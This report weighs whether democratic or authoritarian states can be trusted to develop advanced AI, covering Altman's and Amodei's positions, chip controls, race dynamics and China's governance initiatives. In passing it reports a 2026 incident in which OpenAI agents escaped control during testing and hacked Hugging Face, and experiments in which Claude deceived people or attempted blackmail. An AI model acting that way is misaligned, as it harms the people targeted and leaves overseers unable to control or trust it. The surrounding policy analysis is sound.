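# Democratic and authoritarian states as AI developers: who can be trusted with advanced AI?

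## What is the dispute, and what did Sam Altman argue?

Governments and companies disagree about who should lead the development of advanced artificial intelligence. In 2024 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because authoritarian governments would use AI to entrench their power. That same year Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, argued for an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead and deny its rivals the means to catch up. The Chinese government rejects the idea that democracies should lead, and in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 it declared that every state has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its social system.

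In this report, a democracy is a state whose citizens can remove their government in free elections, and where courts, a free press and opposition parties restrain the government between elections. In an authoritarian state, the rulers face no free elections that could remove them and few independent checks. States fall along a range between the two, and a democracy can lose some of its checks while still holding elections. By these definitions, the United States is a democracy and China is an authoritarian state.

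Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies need computing power, or compute, to train and run these models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. Few firms can make the most advanced chips, so governments can influence AI development in other countries through export controls, which are limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making machines or AI models abroad.

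"Trustworthy" can mean several things, and a developer may do well on one count and badly on another. Misuse concerns what a developer would do with AI. A government that used it to spy on its own citizens would fail that test. Safety concerns how carefully a developer builds AI. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, went rogue during testing and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, as Allen reported in *Axios interview* (2026). OpenAI lost control of the agents but did not intend any harm. Accountability concerns who can correct the developer. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent, a complaint that would stand even if every product worked as intended.

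In the United States, private companies build frontier AI, so trust in the American state and trust in an American firm are separate questions. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of OpenAI, whom they can influence only indirectly, through legislation, lawsuits and their choices as customers. Politicians often treat the two questions as one. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, uses the term "AI nationalism" for the belief that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests simply by building AI. An argument for democratic leadership in AI supports OpenAI only if one accepts some version of that belief.

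### The op-ed of July 2024

In *Who will control the future of AI?*, a Washington Post opinion article published on 25 July 2024, Altman described two possible futures and wrote that there is "no third option". In one, the United States and its allies advance a global AI and spread its benefits widely. In the other, nations or movements with different values use AI to "cement and expand their power".

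Altman saw a danger in authoritarian governments overtaking the United States, which led in AI in 2024. He argued that they were willing to spend enormous sums to do so. As evidence of their intentions, he cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the country that wins the AI race will rule the world, and China's stated aim of leading in AI by 2030. Once ahead, he argued, such governments would keep the scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves. They would also force American and other companies to share user data, find new ways to spy on their own people, and build cyberweapons to use against other countries.

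Altman asked for four measures. American companies should protect their data centres from hackers who might steal training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Government and industry should together build many more data centres and power plants, and train more engineers. Washington should adopt a "commercial diplomacy policy" for AI, with clear export controls and investment rules, and rules on which chips, data and code may be kept in data centres abroad. He argued that open models, which foreign developers can use for free, would help draw more countries into the coalition. Finally, the world should find new ways to set norms for AI, with a focus on safety and a role for poorer countries that earlier technologies had left behind.

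For that last task, Altman floated three institutional models with very different jobs, but did not choose among them. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would need China as a member to be of much use. A network of national AI safety institutes, such as those in Britain and Japan, could come with an investment fund for countries that commit to "democratic AI protocols", which would presumably exclude China. The third model, ICANN, coordinates internet names and addresses and does no inspections. The US government created it in 1998, and it later became an independent nonprofit with representatives from around the world.

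Altman did concede that setting global norms "will require us to engage with China". This is in tension with his claim that no third option exists, though the two can be reconciled, since Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while competing in them. But he did not say whether engaging with China or extending the coalition's lead should take priority when the two conflict, as they would if a safety agreement slowed both sides.

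Altman supported some of his premises. Putin's remark and China's target show ambition, if not capability. Altman argued that America's political system produced its lead by empowering companies, entrepreneurs and academics to research and build, but he did not test this claim by comparing America with China. He assumed the rest, and did not rule out a lasting balance between the two powers, mutual limits, or a future in which a handful of companies inside a democracy hold most of the power. Nothing in the four measures requires an American company to share the benefits of a lead.

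The prediction that authoritarian states would hoard AI's benefits looks weaker than it did in 2024. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that by August 2026 virtually all the major Chinese AI companies were releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while OpenAI kept its strongest models closed. Altman could still be right, because his prediction was about a China in the lead, and a company that is behind has good commercial reasons to give its models away. But these releases are at least awkward for the view that only democratic states develop AI openly.

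Nearly the whole argument concerns misuse by foreign governments. Altman did not discuss what an American president, agency or company might do with the same lead. He mentioned safety only in a phrase in the fourth measure and another near the end. The "security" in the first measure means protecting models from theft, which does not make a dangerous model any less dangerous. For accountability, he suggested a possible international body but no domestic mechanism. The day before publication, Altman told Axios that the "small 'd' democratic" world had to win, yet he proposed no way for its citizens to overrule OpenAI.

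Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws, made much the same complaint within hours in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). He agreed with Altman on cybersecurity and clear export controls, but called the safety component "vaporware", a term for products that are announced but never ship. He said Altman was asking for investments that would help Altman's own business, with no immediate regulation and only vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future. Green-Lowe wanted Congress to write the rules itself. The criticism is stronger because Altman had once gone further. In May 2023 he proposed to Congress an agency that would license the most powerful models and revoke licences where necessary, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of a later interview. His op-ed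 fourteen months later left out the licensing proposal.

### The charge of self-interest

Other readers saw Altman's argument as a sales pitch. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that Altman wanted to make AI a "national champion", an industry that gets subsidies by presenting itself as essential to American power. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell pointed out that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from AI companies, but not about AI companies taking it from the people who created it.

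Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, and three co-authors have since traced how the technology industry used the idea of a race with China to win policies it wanted. One of the co-authors described their findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). The practice predates ChatGPT. In 2018, when Facebook faced new rules after a privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that told Californians a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would let China take the lead.

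Altman's part in the dispute goes back to 2017, when he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of work; the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs.) Transformer, which takes the episode from the New Yorker, adds that one official later concluded it was just a sales pitch.

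In 2025, the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI's written response mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to the rivalry between the two countries. The proposals included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. A company in OpenAI's position would want all of these even without a rivalry with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" alongside similar language from Anthropic and Google.

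People have also used the race to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration cited it to restrict chip sales to China from October 2022. Under President Trump, Nvidia and the White House adviser David Sacks cited it to argue for wider sales, so that the world would run on American technology. If the same premise can support both policies, a government needs other reasons to choose between them.

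Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this with approval. No study of American lobbying can settle whether China is in fact racing to build AGI. The same paper also warns that China may come to feel it has to race if the story becomes widely accepted, a risk that exists whether or not China is racing now.

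Altman's self-interest does not make his argument wrong. Transformer, whose main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, allows that some advocates of the race are true believers with legitimate concerns. Motive matters most when a claim rests on the speaker's word alone, as Altman's account of a secret Chinese programme did. The official's verdict on that account is a reason to discount similar claims. But anyone can compare his claim that authoritarian governments would use AI for surveillance with what those governments have done. Self-interest is perhaps most useful for explaining the gaps in the op-ed, since OpenAI had strong reasons to ask for power plants but little reason to ask for inspectors.

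### "Democratic AI" as a programme

*AI's global race in the dark* (Axios, 2025) described how, by July 2025, promoters of the race routinely presented the choice as one between free American AI and a Chinese alternative under Communist Party control. OpenAI had by then built a line of business on this argument. In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* (May 2025), OpenAI defined democratic AI as AI whose development and use protect long-standing democratic principles. It gave three examples: people decide for themselves how they use and steer AI, governments do not use it to gather power, and companies compete in a free market. The examples do not include elections, courts or public oversight of AI companies. Still, this definition is better than the one implied in 2024 because it depends on what people and governments do with AI, which an outsider could check.

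A partner country would get help with a data centre, a version of ChatGPT customised for its citizens and a start-up fund. In return, it would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and so in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI promised to coordinate the projects with the US government and aimed for ten in the first phase. In a companion paper on security, OpenAI listed extending its own technological lead as its first principle, followed by a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that expanding abroad would be one key to making the company's massive investments pay off.

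The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* set out plans for a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and for Emirati investment in American data centres. The company described the wider programme as "rooted in democratic values". MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* pointed out that Freedom House and Human Rights Watch rank the country among the worst in the world for political rights.

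OpenAI defended Stargate UAE as a way to gain influence. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said in Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) that the company hoped to bring as many countries as possible "onto the U.S. rails". The reasoning is that the Emirates will buy AI from somebody, and an American supplier is better than a Chinese one. There is some evidence for this kind of leverage, since the Emirates had already cut the Chinese company Huawei out of their networks to secure a $1.5 billion Microsoft investment in G42, the Emirati partner in Stargate UAE. But Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations told MEA Tech Watch that the Chinese AI already used in Emirati surveillance would persist for years. Other critics feared that American chips and know-how would leak to China through Abu Dhabi.

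Even if the defence succeeds, it shows only that American influence has grown. OpenAI's definition requires that governments not use AI to amass control, and it is hard to say whether the Gulf project meets that requirement. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* asked whether a ChatGPT customised for an undemocratic government would give the same answers about political dissent or the rights of women and minorities, and found no clear limits in OpenAI's documents. Later, in February 2026, OpenAI pointed to a set of principles for localising ChatGPT. The Gulf project also undermines the op-ed's claim that there are only two options, because OpenAI has helped to create a third, in which an authoritarian government runs American AI with Washington's support.

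In 2026 Altman shifted his emphasis, though the contest between democracies and authoritarians was still at the core of his position in July, according to Stan's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (2026). That same month, he named control of AI by a single company as one of his biggest fears, according to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI also signed an open letter with Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others opposing restrictions on open models, a position that would keep Chinese models available to Americans (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

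The Hugging Face breach made safety a more prominent issue. Altman told Fortune, in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control it. He also called for an agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping, which he thought could fit on one page. It would set rules for testing and monitoring before either side went further, with oversight by both countries or an international body. In Ma's *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (2026), he said neither country should take "loss-of-control risk in the race to beat the other country". Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. Such oversight would bind both OpenAI and its Chinese rivals, which none of the four measures of 2024 clearly did.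 About two weeks later, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

By October, Altman's position had shifted somewhat from the op-ed. He still wanted the United States to have the strongest models and the most compute, but not to reserve the benefits for Americans. In Huxiu's condensed version of the interview, he warned that excessive restrictions could leave AI in the hands of a few companies or even one superpower, which he considered a disaster alongside loss of control. He also criticised chip controls as a Cold War habit. He said they treat chips like uranium centrifuges, even though a developer can train a model in one country and send the weights to another over a cable. Later that month, congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that OpenAI had stopped pushing for chip export controls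 on China (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). Anthropic had been asking for tighter controls as recently as July.

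## How would Amodei's coalition of democracies work, and would it make AI safer?

Amodei made a more detailed case for democratic leadership than Altman did, including how a lead might end in a settlement with the countries left behind. He first made it in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine and poverty. The essay concerns "powerful AI", his term for AI that outperforms leading human experts in most fields and can run in millions of copies.

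Amodei expected advanced AI to improve health and relieve poverty almost by its nature. But he saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace, since it seemed likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He thought democracies would have to act deliberately if they wanted an advantage.

### The bargain of 2024

In the entente strategy, a coalition of democracies first secures its supply of chips and chipmaking machines. It scales quickly, building larger and more capable models, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to the same equipment. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) takes "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI. Once ahead, even temporarily, the coalition uses AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, offered to more and more countries in exchange for supporting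 the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. As countries join, the worst adversaries become isolated, and eventually they do better by giving up the contest and taking the benefits than by fighting a stronger opponent.

Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower launched in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The programme's record is mixed. North (2025), a critic who annotated the essay, considered it a disappointment because the nuclear stand-off continued. India used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes, to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. A coalition that ran its AI from its own data centres could at least cut off a partner that broke its promises.

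Amodei hoped that the bargain, if it held, could lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had recently argued that liberal democracy had no serious rival left. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of how AI companies claim authority, interprets the phrase as a claim that AI will make democracy's victory permanent, but Amodei wrote only that the strategy could "optimistically" lead to an eternal 1991. The comparison is also awkward because democracy in Russia did not last.

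The last step of the strategy seems the least secure because it assumes that an isolated government will weigh up its prospects and accept the terms. A government that expected its rival to gain unbeatable weapons might instead steal the models, sabotage the data centres or start a war while it still could. Amodei's outline of the strategy does not deal with that case. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

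A lead might also do little for people who already live under authoritarian rule. North pointed out that governments can do great harm at home with primitive AI, whoever has the best models. Amodei's answer in 2024 was that democracies could use superior AI to get information past the censors. By 2026 he was less hopeful, and wrote that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. The strategy is therefore better suited to stopping an authoritarian state from dominating others than from using AI against its own citizens.

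### What Amodei changed

In 2024 Amodei treated democracies mainly as the side to arm with AI. In January 2026, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* ranked them second among the actors he feared would use AI to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party came first because it combines strong AI, autocratic rule and a working surveillance state. He included democracies because AI tools need so few people to operate them. A government that wants to turn its army on its own citizens normally needs many soldiers to obey, and a drone army would remove that check. Non-democratic countries with large data centres came third because their governments could seize those centres. AI companies came fourth, and Amodei, who runs one, admitted that this was awkward to say.

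Amodei argued that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, but only with safeguards, because he feared that a handful of people could command a drone army on their own. These limits address much of the misuse by democracies that Altman's op-ed left out. But they work only if a government accepts them, as Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon showed.

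In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei said Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which are in the third group, and conceded that this would probably enrich dictators.

The 2024 essay did not specify how large a lead the coalition needed. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) proposed locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. It estimated that American models were then at least several months ahead. To widen the gap, it asked the US government to stop chip smuggling and the use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, punish distillation attacks, and promote exports of American AI. In a distillation attack, a company opens thousands of fraudulent accounts with a competitor and trains its own model on the answers. All these measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors or enlarge the market for American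 AI, so the charge of self-interest made against Altman applies here too.

A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out members' obligations. They would share chips and chip-making equipment freely, keep both from adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, spread the economic benefits and defend one another. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. His suggested safeguards include bans on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and on the bulk analysis of personal data that governments buy from private companies.

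These terms differ substantially from Amodei's 2024 proposal, which required members to support a strategy to promote democracy. Members would now have to restrain their own use of AI, and outsiders could in principle check whether they did. The United States itself would have trouble qualifying, because Amodei proposed the safeguards as new policy and American law still allowed the bulk purchases of data when he wrote.

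### How much do chips decide?

Every version of the strategy depends on chips. In January 2026 Amodei called chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and judged that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity. He expected powerful AI to arrive before China caught up, so a blockade on chips to China would need to hold only until then. If powerful AI arrives later, China may have its own supply.

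The gap in compute is wide. Anthropic cites one analysis in which Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, by total processing power, and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that with tighter controls America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That figure compares two sites rather than two countries, but it is consistent with the others.

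If Chinese developers had so little compute, it is harder to explain why their models were only months behind. Anthropic says this is because the developers got around the controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asia, which American law permits because it covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. If such workarounds are the main reason Chinese models were so close, better enforcement would widen the lead.

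Another possible reason is that developers can do more with the same chips. In May, Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI performance had historically come from using more compute. But in December, its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models, had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

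The two statements could both be true. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic had likewise argued in May that more compute allows more experiments and so yields better algorithms. But copying a method usually takes fewer resources than discovering it. A Chinese company that learns how an American model works does not have to repeat every experiment that led to it.

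Chip controls can slow China down, but they don't guarantee a lead of 12 to 24 months. To hold a lead that long, American companies would also have to keep their methods secret. That would weaken safety and accountability, because outside researchers could not check those methods.

### A suicide race, or time for safety?

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on AI safety, argues that the strategy fails whatever one thinks of China. If the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both sides will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Both sides lose if either builds AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

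He would have the United States and China each adopt binding safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as they already do for medicines and aircraft. Controllable AI tools could go ahead at full speed, but AGI would have to wait until its developer could give a quantitative guarantee of control. Neither government would need to trust the other at the start, which is a strength of the plan. But a government that believed it could control AGI would be tempted to build it while its rival waited, so the plan works only if both take the danger seriously.

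Anthropic shares the fear that labs will cut corners but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A clear American lead would relieve that pressure. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage.

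This reply works only if the leader uses some of its lead for safety. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing and democracies use the extra time to set rules and norms, but nobody clearly slows down. Several American labs share the frontier in that scenario, so each would still have the others close behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If so, a lead over China would remove only part of the pressure to move fast.

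Amodei had conceded much of this in January, when he wrote that competition between companies would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of losing control of AI, and that he saw legislation as the only solution. In June he proposed a law modelled on aviation safety. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models, and the government could block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. A lead over China might make Congress more willing to pass such a law, but until Congress passed it, the lead would do little to restrain American companies.

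By September, Amodei no longer wanted to scale quickly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), Amodei argued in a follow-up essay that America had other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei still supported tighter chip controls.

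The later position separates export controls from scaling quickly, which the 2024 strategy combined. Denying chips to a rival can widen the coalition's lead without any member speeding up. Tegmark's argument is strong against scaling quickly and much weaker against export controls, though the controls may still persuade Beijing that it is in a race.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose that a democratic lead in powerful AI is worth 100, an authoritarian lead is worth 20, and loss of control is worth 0. If the democracies race, they have an 80% chance of leading, provided nobody loses control. If they show restraint, they have a 50% chance of leading and a 5% risk that somebody loses control.

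Restraint is then worth 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20), which is 57. Racing is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20, which is 84, if nobody loses control of the AI. If *p* is the risk of losing control in a race, racing is better only when (1 − *p*) × 84 is more than 57, so *p* must be below about 32%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Value of restraint | Value of racing if control holds | Racing is better if its risk is below |
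|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 57 | 84 | about 32% |
| The rival races in response, so the 80% falls to 60% | 57 | 68 | about 16% |
| An authoritarian lead is worth 60 | 76 | 92 | about 17% |
| Chip controls give a restrained coalition a 70% chance of leading | 72 | 84 | about 14% |

The two sides disagree most about *p*. Tegmark thinks it overwhelmingly likely that scaling quickly would produce AGI before anyone could control it, which would put the risk far above every threshold in the table. Amodei accepts that the risk is real, and has reported experiments in which Claude deceived people or tried to blackmail them. But he denies that disaster is inevitable or even that theory alone can show it is probable. Anthropic's argument about breathing room is that a large lead would lower *p*.

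They also disagree about how China would respond. Tegmark expects it to race if the West does, while Anthropic believes that it already wants to lead and that a shortage of chips is holding it back. So the second row is partly a question about export controls.

The value of an authoritarian lead is also disputed. Amodei fears a global dictatorship that nobody could overthrow, and would probably put the figure at 20 or lower. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. The figure of 100 for a democratic lead is open to question too, because Amodei counts democracies and AI companies among the threats.

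The example leaves out an agreement with China, which could reduce the risk of losing control without giving up the lead. In January, Amodei was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except perhaps on biological weapons, but by September he was looking to China for cooperation. A freelance policy adviser, in a reader's letter to The Straits Times titled *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), said it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger".

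### Who would check the members?

Jordan Ryan, who writes on AI governance, objected in June 2026 that a closed coalition lacks verification and legitimacy. Amodei's membership terms partly answer the objection about legitimacy. He would start with like-minded democracies, then admit other countries that met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world, so outsiders would know roughly what they had to change to join. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

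But the founders would write the standards before other countries joined. Amodei does not explain who would judge applications, or whether later members could change the rules. He also wants the coalition to make staying outside less and less attractive. A country that joined because it could not otherwise buy chips would hardly have agreed to the rules freely.

Open membership would help even less with verification. Under Amodei's proposals, independent testers would check companies' models, and members would coordinate their safety rules. But his essay includes no inspectors to check whether a member government was using AI for repression, and no procedure for expelling one that was. China, whose AI programme the coalition would most need to inspect, would be outside unless it accepted the terms.

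An agreement with China to slow down would need its own inspections, and Kaplan's figures suggest these could become harder. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that most proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring compute. If developers can train a frontier model with fewer than 10^26 operations, they might soon be able to do so on smaller clusters that nobody monitors. Another user replied that Kaplan's figure covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest may have used more compute.

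## What does China propose instead, and does it answer the question of trust?

China objects to the idea of a club of trusted developers and wants all states to write the rules together. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, through which China finances infrastructure abroad. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, then submitted the text to the General Assembly in his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The text is a short, non-binding statement of principles.

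### The clauses

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, centers on a clause that gives all countries equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". In Chinese diplomacy, "social system" means a country's political and economic order, so the clause covers one-party states. China also opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI, and it opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text names no country, but American chip controls fit its description of coercive measures, and the coalition that Amodei proposed a year later fits its description of exclusive groups.

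The official English text does not contain the word "hegemony", though Chinese officials used it later. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) told a UN meeting that states must prevent AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony". Ma also dropped "social system" from the list of differences that should not matter, which became "size, strength and wealth". This change makes the principle sound more like a plea for poor countries than a defence of one-party rule.

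On sovereignty, China asks AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' social systems. The ban on manipulation appears in a clause about respecting other states, though read literally it would also cover a government that manipulates its own public. A company that sold surveillance tools to a foreign government would comply with the clause as long as that government's laws allowed them. The clause on malicious use lists terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, but not governments. For military AI, China asks only for a "prudent and responsible attitude".

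The safety clause is more concrete. China wants tests graded by risk, AI that always stays under human control, and systems that can be reviewed, monitored and traced. Altman and Amodei have since asked for much the same. The text does not specify who would run the tests, what would happen to a model that failed, or which humans would be in control. In practice, "human control" means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

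China also calls for developers to share AI on open-source terms, and Chinese companies have largely done so. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. By August it ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, behind two versions of Claude. But Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that government agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. If Beijing restricts downloads now that Chinese models are near the frontier, Altman's prediction that authoritarian states would hoard AI will look more plausible than it did in the summer.

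The last clause calls for a stronger voice for developing countries and supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI.

### Equal states and their citizens

The argument behind these clauses is that AI will affect every country, so the rules for it need everyone's consent, which states give on behalf of their peoples. A group of states therefore may not exclude a state because they dislike its political system. On this view, legitimacy comes from taking part as equals, and the question of which states deserve trust never arises.

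The weak step in China's argument is the assumption that a state speaks for its people whatever its political system. In the Initiative, China lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, and calls for privacy, non-discrimination and "accountability mechanisms". It also welcomes help from civil organisations and individuals in governing AI. But no clause gives citizens a court, regulator or vote they could use to hold their own government to these principles. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control rather than protect individual liberties.

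China's defenders can reasonably reply that a coalition led by the United States gives most of the world no vote either. Kenyans can remove their own government, but they have no such power over the American president or OpenAI. Under Amodei's plan, the founding members would write the standards before Kenya could apply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China, wrote more bluntly, in a post that Transformer quotes, that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

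The reply exposes a gap in the democratic case. Elections make a government answerable to its own voters, who may not care much what its AI does to foreigners. China's remedy helps Kenyans, because their elected government would get a say, but it does much less for Belarusians, who cannot vote out the government that would hold their seat.

Having an equal right to develop AI also does not mean that a developer is safe. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members a right to peaceful nuclear energy whatever their politics, but those without nuclear weapons must accept inspections. A similar bargain for AI would be compatible with everything China says about equality, but the Initiative includes the right without requiring inspections.

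### From the UN to Shanghai

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments first met to discuss AI in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that neither body can make binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. China calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, but it gives up little by supporting a forum that cannot bind anyone.

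The US government wants less international governance of AI. Basu describes Washington as retreating from global AI institutions, and says diplomacy in its 2025 AI Action Plan amounts to countering Chinese influence in international bodies, with no agenda of its own. In November 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. China can therefore present itself as the UN's defender with little competition.

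Meanwhile, China built an institution of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists them:

| Region | Founding signatories, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Oman |
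| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Latin America | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia |

Eight more countries soon signed, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. Many of WAICO's signatories have authoritarian governments, but Brazil, Indonesia, Senegal and South Africa hold competitive elections. By November, China counted 38 founding members and its legislature had ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

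WAICO may train officials, match countries that need AI with suppliers, align technical standards and encourage open-source projects. It covers only civilian AI, so it cannot address the military uses that Altman and Amodei fear most. Its listed functions do not include inspections. Its Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds, so China has no formal veto. If all 38 states ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision over China's objection. China's influence would come from hosting the organisation and supplying much of what members want from it. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

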